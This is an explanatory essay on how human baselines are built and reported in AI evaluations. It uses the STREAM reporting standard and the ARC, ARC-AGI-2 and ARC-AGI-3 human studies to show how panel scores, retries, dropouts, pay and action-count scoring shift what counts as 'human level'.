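*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its requirements for human baselines would suit most other tests too.

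| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Margins of error, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time spent on a typical question, and any problems |
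| No human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Evidence for the reason, and the weaknesses of the alternative |

Several of these items draw on a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the paper identifies small samples as a frequent fault and recommends the kind of sample-size calculation shown above. Wei and colleagues also object to claims that a model is "above human average" when no one has specified which humans. They warn that researchers sometimes shorten the human test to save money, which makes the human and model scores harder to compare.

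STREAM grades how a study is reported, not how well it was done. A developer could earn full credit for a baseline drawn from three unmotivated volunteers if the report described them, though readers could then at least see that the baseline was weak.

If the human participants are tired or unmotivated, their scores will be too low. This exaggerates the model's danger in a safety test and its capability in an advertisement.

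### "Human level" on the ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, shows how much a human baseline depends on what researchers count. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people online on all 800 public puzzles. Each person received five puzzles and had three attempts at each, and about ten people tried every puzzle. These are the results for the 400 harder ones, known as the evaluation set:

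| Attempts allowed | Average person | Range allowing for dropouts | At least one person succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 41.6–54.6% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 52.4–65.4% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 55.9–68.9% | 98.8% |

Giving participants two extra attempts raised their average score by 16 points. Counting a puzzle as solved if anyone solved it raised the score much more. About a quarter of the participants quit early, so LeGris and colleagues calculated a range, assuming that the dropouts would have failed all their remaining puzzles for the low end and solved them all for the high end.

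The last column reports the score of a panel credited with its best member's answer on each puzzle, not the score of any one person, since nobody saw more than a handful of the puzzles. Such a panel's score rises quickly with its size. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of solving each puzzle in the easier half of a set and a 30% chance on each puzzle in the harder half. One person would average 60%, a panel of three would solve about 83% of the puzzles, and a panel of ten would solve about 99%. A fair comparison for the panel of ten would be a model run ten separate times and also credited with its best answer on each puzzle.

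A single person can also do very well. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder set of puzzles, reports that two people who tested the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

For the new set, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. LeGris and colleagues had paid $10, with a possible $1 bonus, for an experiment that took about half an hour. The results don't show how much the higher pay helped, because the two studies used different puzzles.

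The ARC-AGI-2 test produced at least four human figures:

- **62%** of all attempts succeeded, including those on puzzles that the team later dropped.
- **66%** of attempts succeeded on the puzzles that it kept.
- **75%** is the success rate when the team groups the results by puzzle.
- **100%** of the final puzzles had at least two solvers.

The first three figures count viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, so people who looked briefly and skipped it lowered the averages. The last figure was almost guaranteed because the team dropped puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. It shows that each puzzle can be solved, but not that a typical person can solve them all.

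In May 2025, the best model that Chollet and colleagues listed scored 3.0%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. Even a system with only four graphics processors and no internet access scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, according to *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). The hidden puzzles were about as hard for people as the rest of the evaluation puzzles, so the winner is well above the average person but still below the panel. Nobody has published one person's score on the whole hidden set, so it is unclear whether the winner beats the best individuals.

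### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces puzzles with small games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes testing 486 people in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. This is a low bar, because a game that each player had only a 20% chance of finishing would still pass 62% of the time.

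For each level, the foundation sets the human baseline at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. It scores a model on the level by dividing this baseline by the model's own number of actions and squaring the result, with a cap on the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline.

People who failed the level do not affect this baseline. Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 30. A model that needs 40 actions scores (30/40)², or 56%. Against the fastest person it would have scored 25%. By the same formula, with scores capped at 100%, the ten people average only 38%, so "human level" here is well above what the average participant achieved.

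Pay and time limits probably affected the human results too. The foundation asked people to stop after 20 minutes on a game, but failed attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for successful ones, so many people evidently gave up long before the limit. The $5 bonus for each completed game gave people a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one, and the foundation excluded a small group who rushed through the games in this way.

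Models went from far below this baseline to matching it within months. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the software that connected it to the game (the harness). With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Human players remember their earlier reasoning without writing it down, so the second harness seems closer to the conditions they play under.

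ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The organization revised five metrics after the launch (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*), so the finer details should be treated with some caution. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the second kind of harness by December.

### Which people for which claim

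A claim about ordinary human ability should be tested against average people, and a claim about skilled work should be tested against experts. Experts are expensive. STREAM's sample text describes an imaginary baseline of 15 experts who average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. At $200 an hour for up to eight hours each, they could cost up to $24,000. Halving the width of that interval would take about 60 experts and up to $96,000.

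For some tasks, researchers cannot recruit experts. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, no background that people reported, including programming experience and skill at puzzles, clearly predicted how well they did, so researchers could identify the best solvers only from their results.

Online samples are larger and cheaper than laboratory samples. The basic fees in the online H-ARC study came to about $17,000 at most, while the 515 in-person sessions for ARC-AGI-2 cost at least $59,000. Online studies need attention checks and a plan for handling participants who quit. Laboratories allow closer control, but they do not guarantee precise timing. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, pictures meant to appear for 80 milliseconds mostly appeared for 80 to 85 milliseconds online and 69 to 121 in person, according to the logged times.

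With a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between testing more people and running more trials per person. Vision scientists often test a few observers on many trials each. Measuring error consistency takes about 1,000 trials per observer, but a claim about the average person requires testing more people.

| Claim | Suitable human data |
|---|---|
| People can do this task | At least two people who solved each item independently |
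| The model beats a typical adult | The average of a broad sample on the same items, with a margin of error |
| The model matches professionals | Experts with stated qualifications, their usual tools and enough time |
| The model beats the best people | The top scorers, retested on new items |
| The model judges as people do | Individual graded ratings from many people per item |
| The model sees as people do at a glance | A few observers with many precisely timed trials |

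Top scorers need a second test because a top score is partly luck. If 100 people guess at 20 yes-or-no questions, the highest scorer will probably get about 15 right, but should expect only 10 on the next 20. An average can be checked by testing a new group. CogGym did this and found that the new averages followed the old ones closely but not perfectly, so a model that beats one group's average by a point or two may not beat the next group's.
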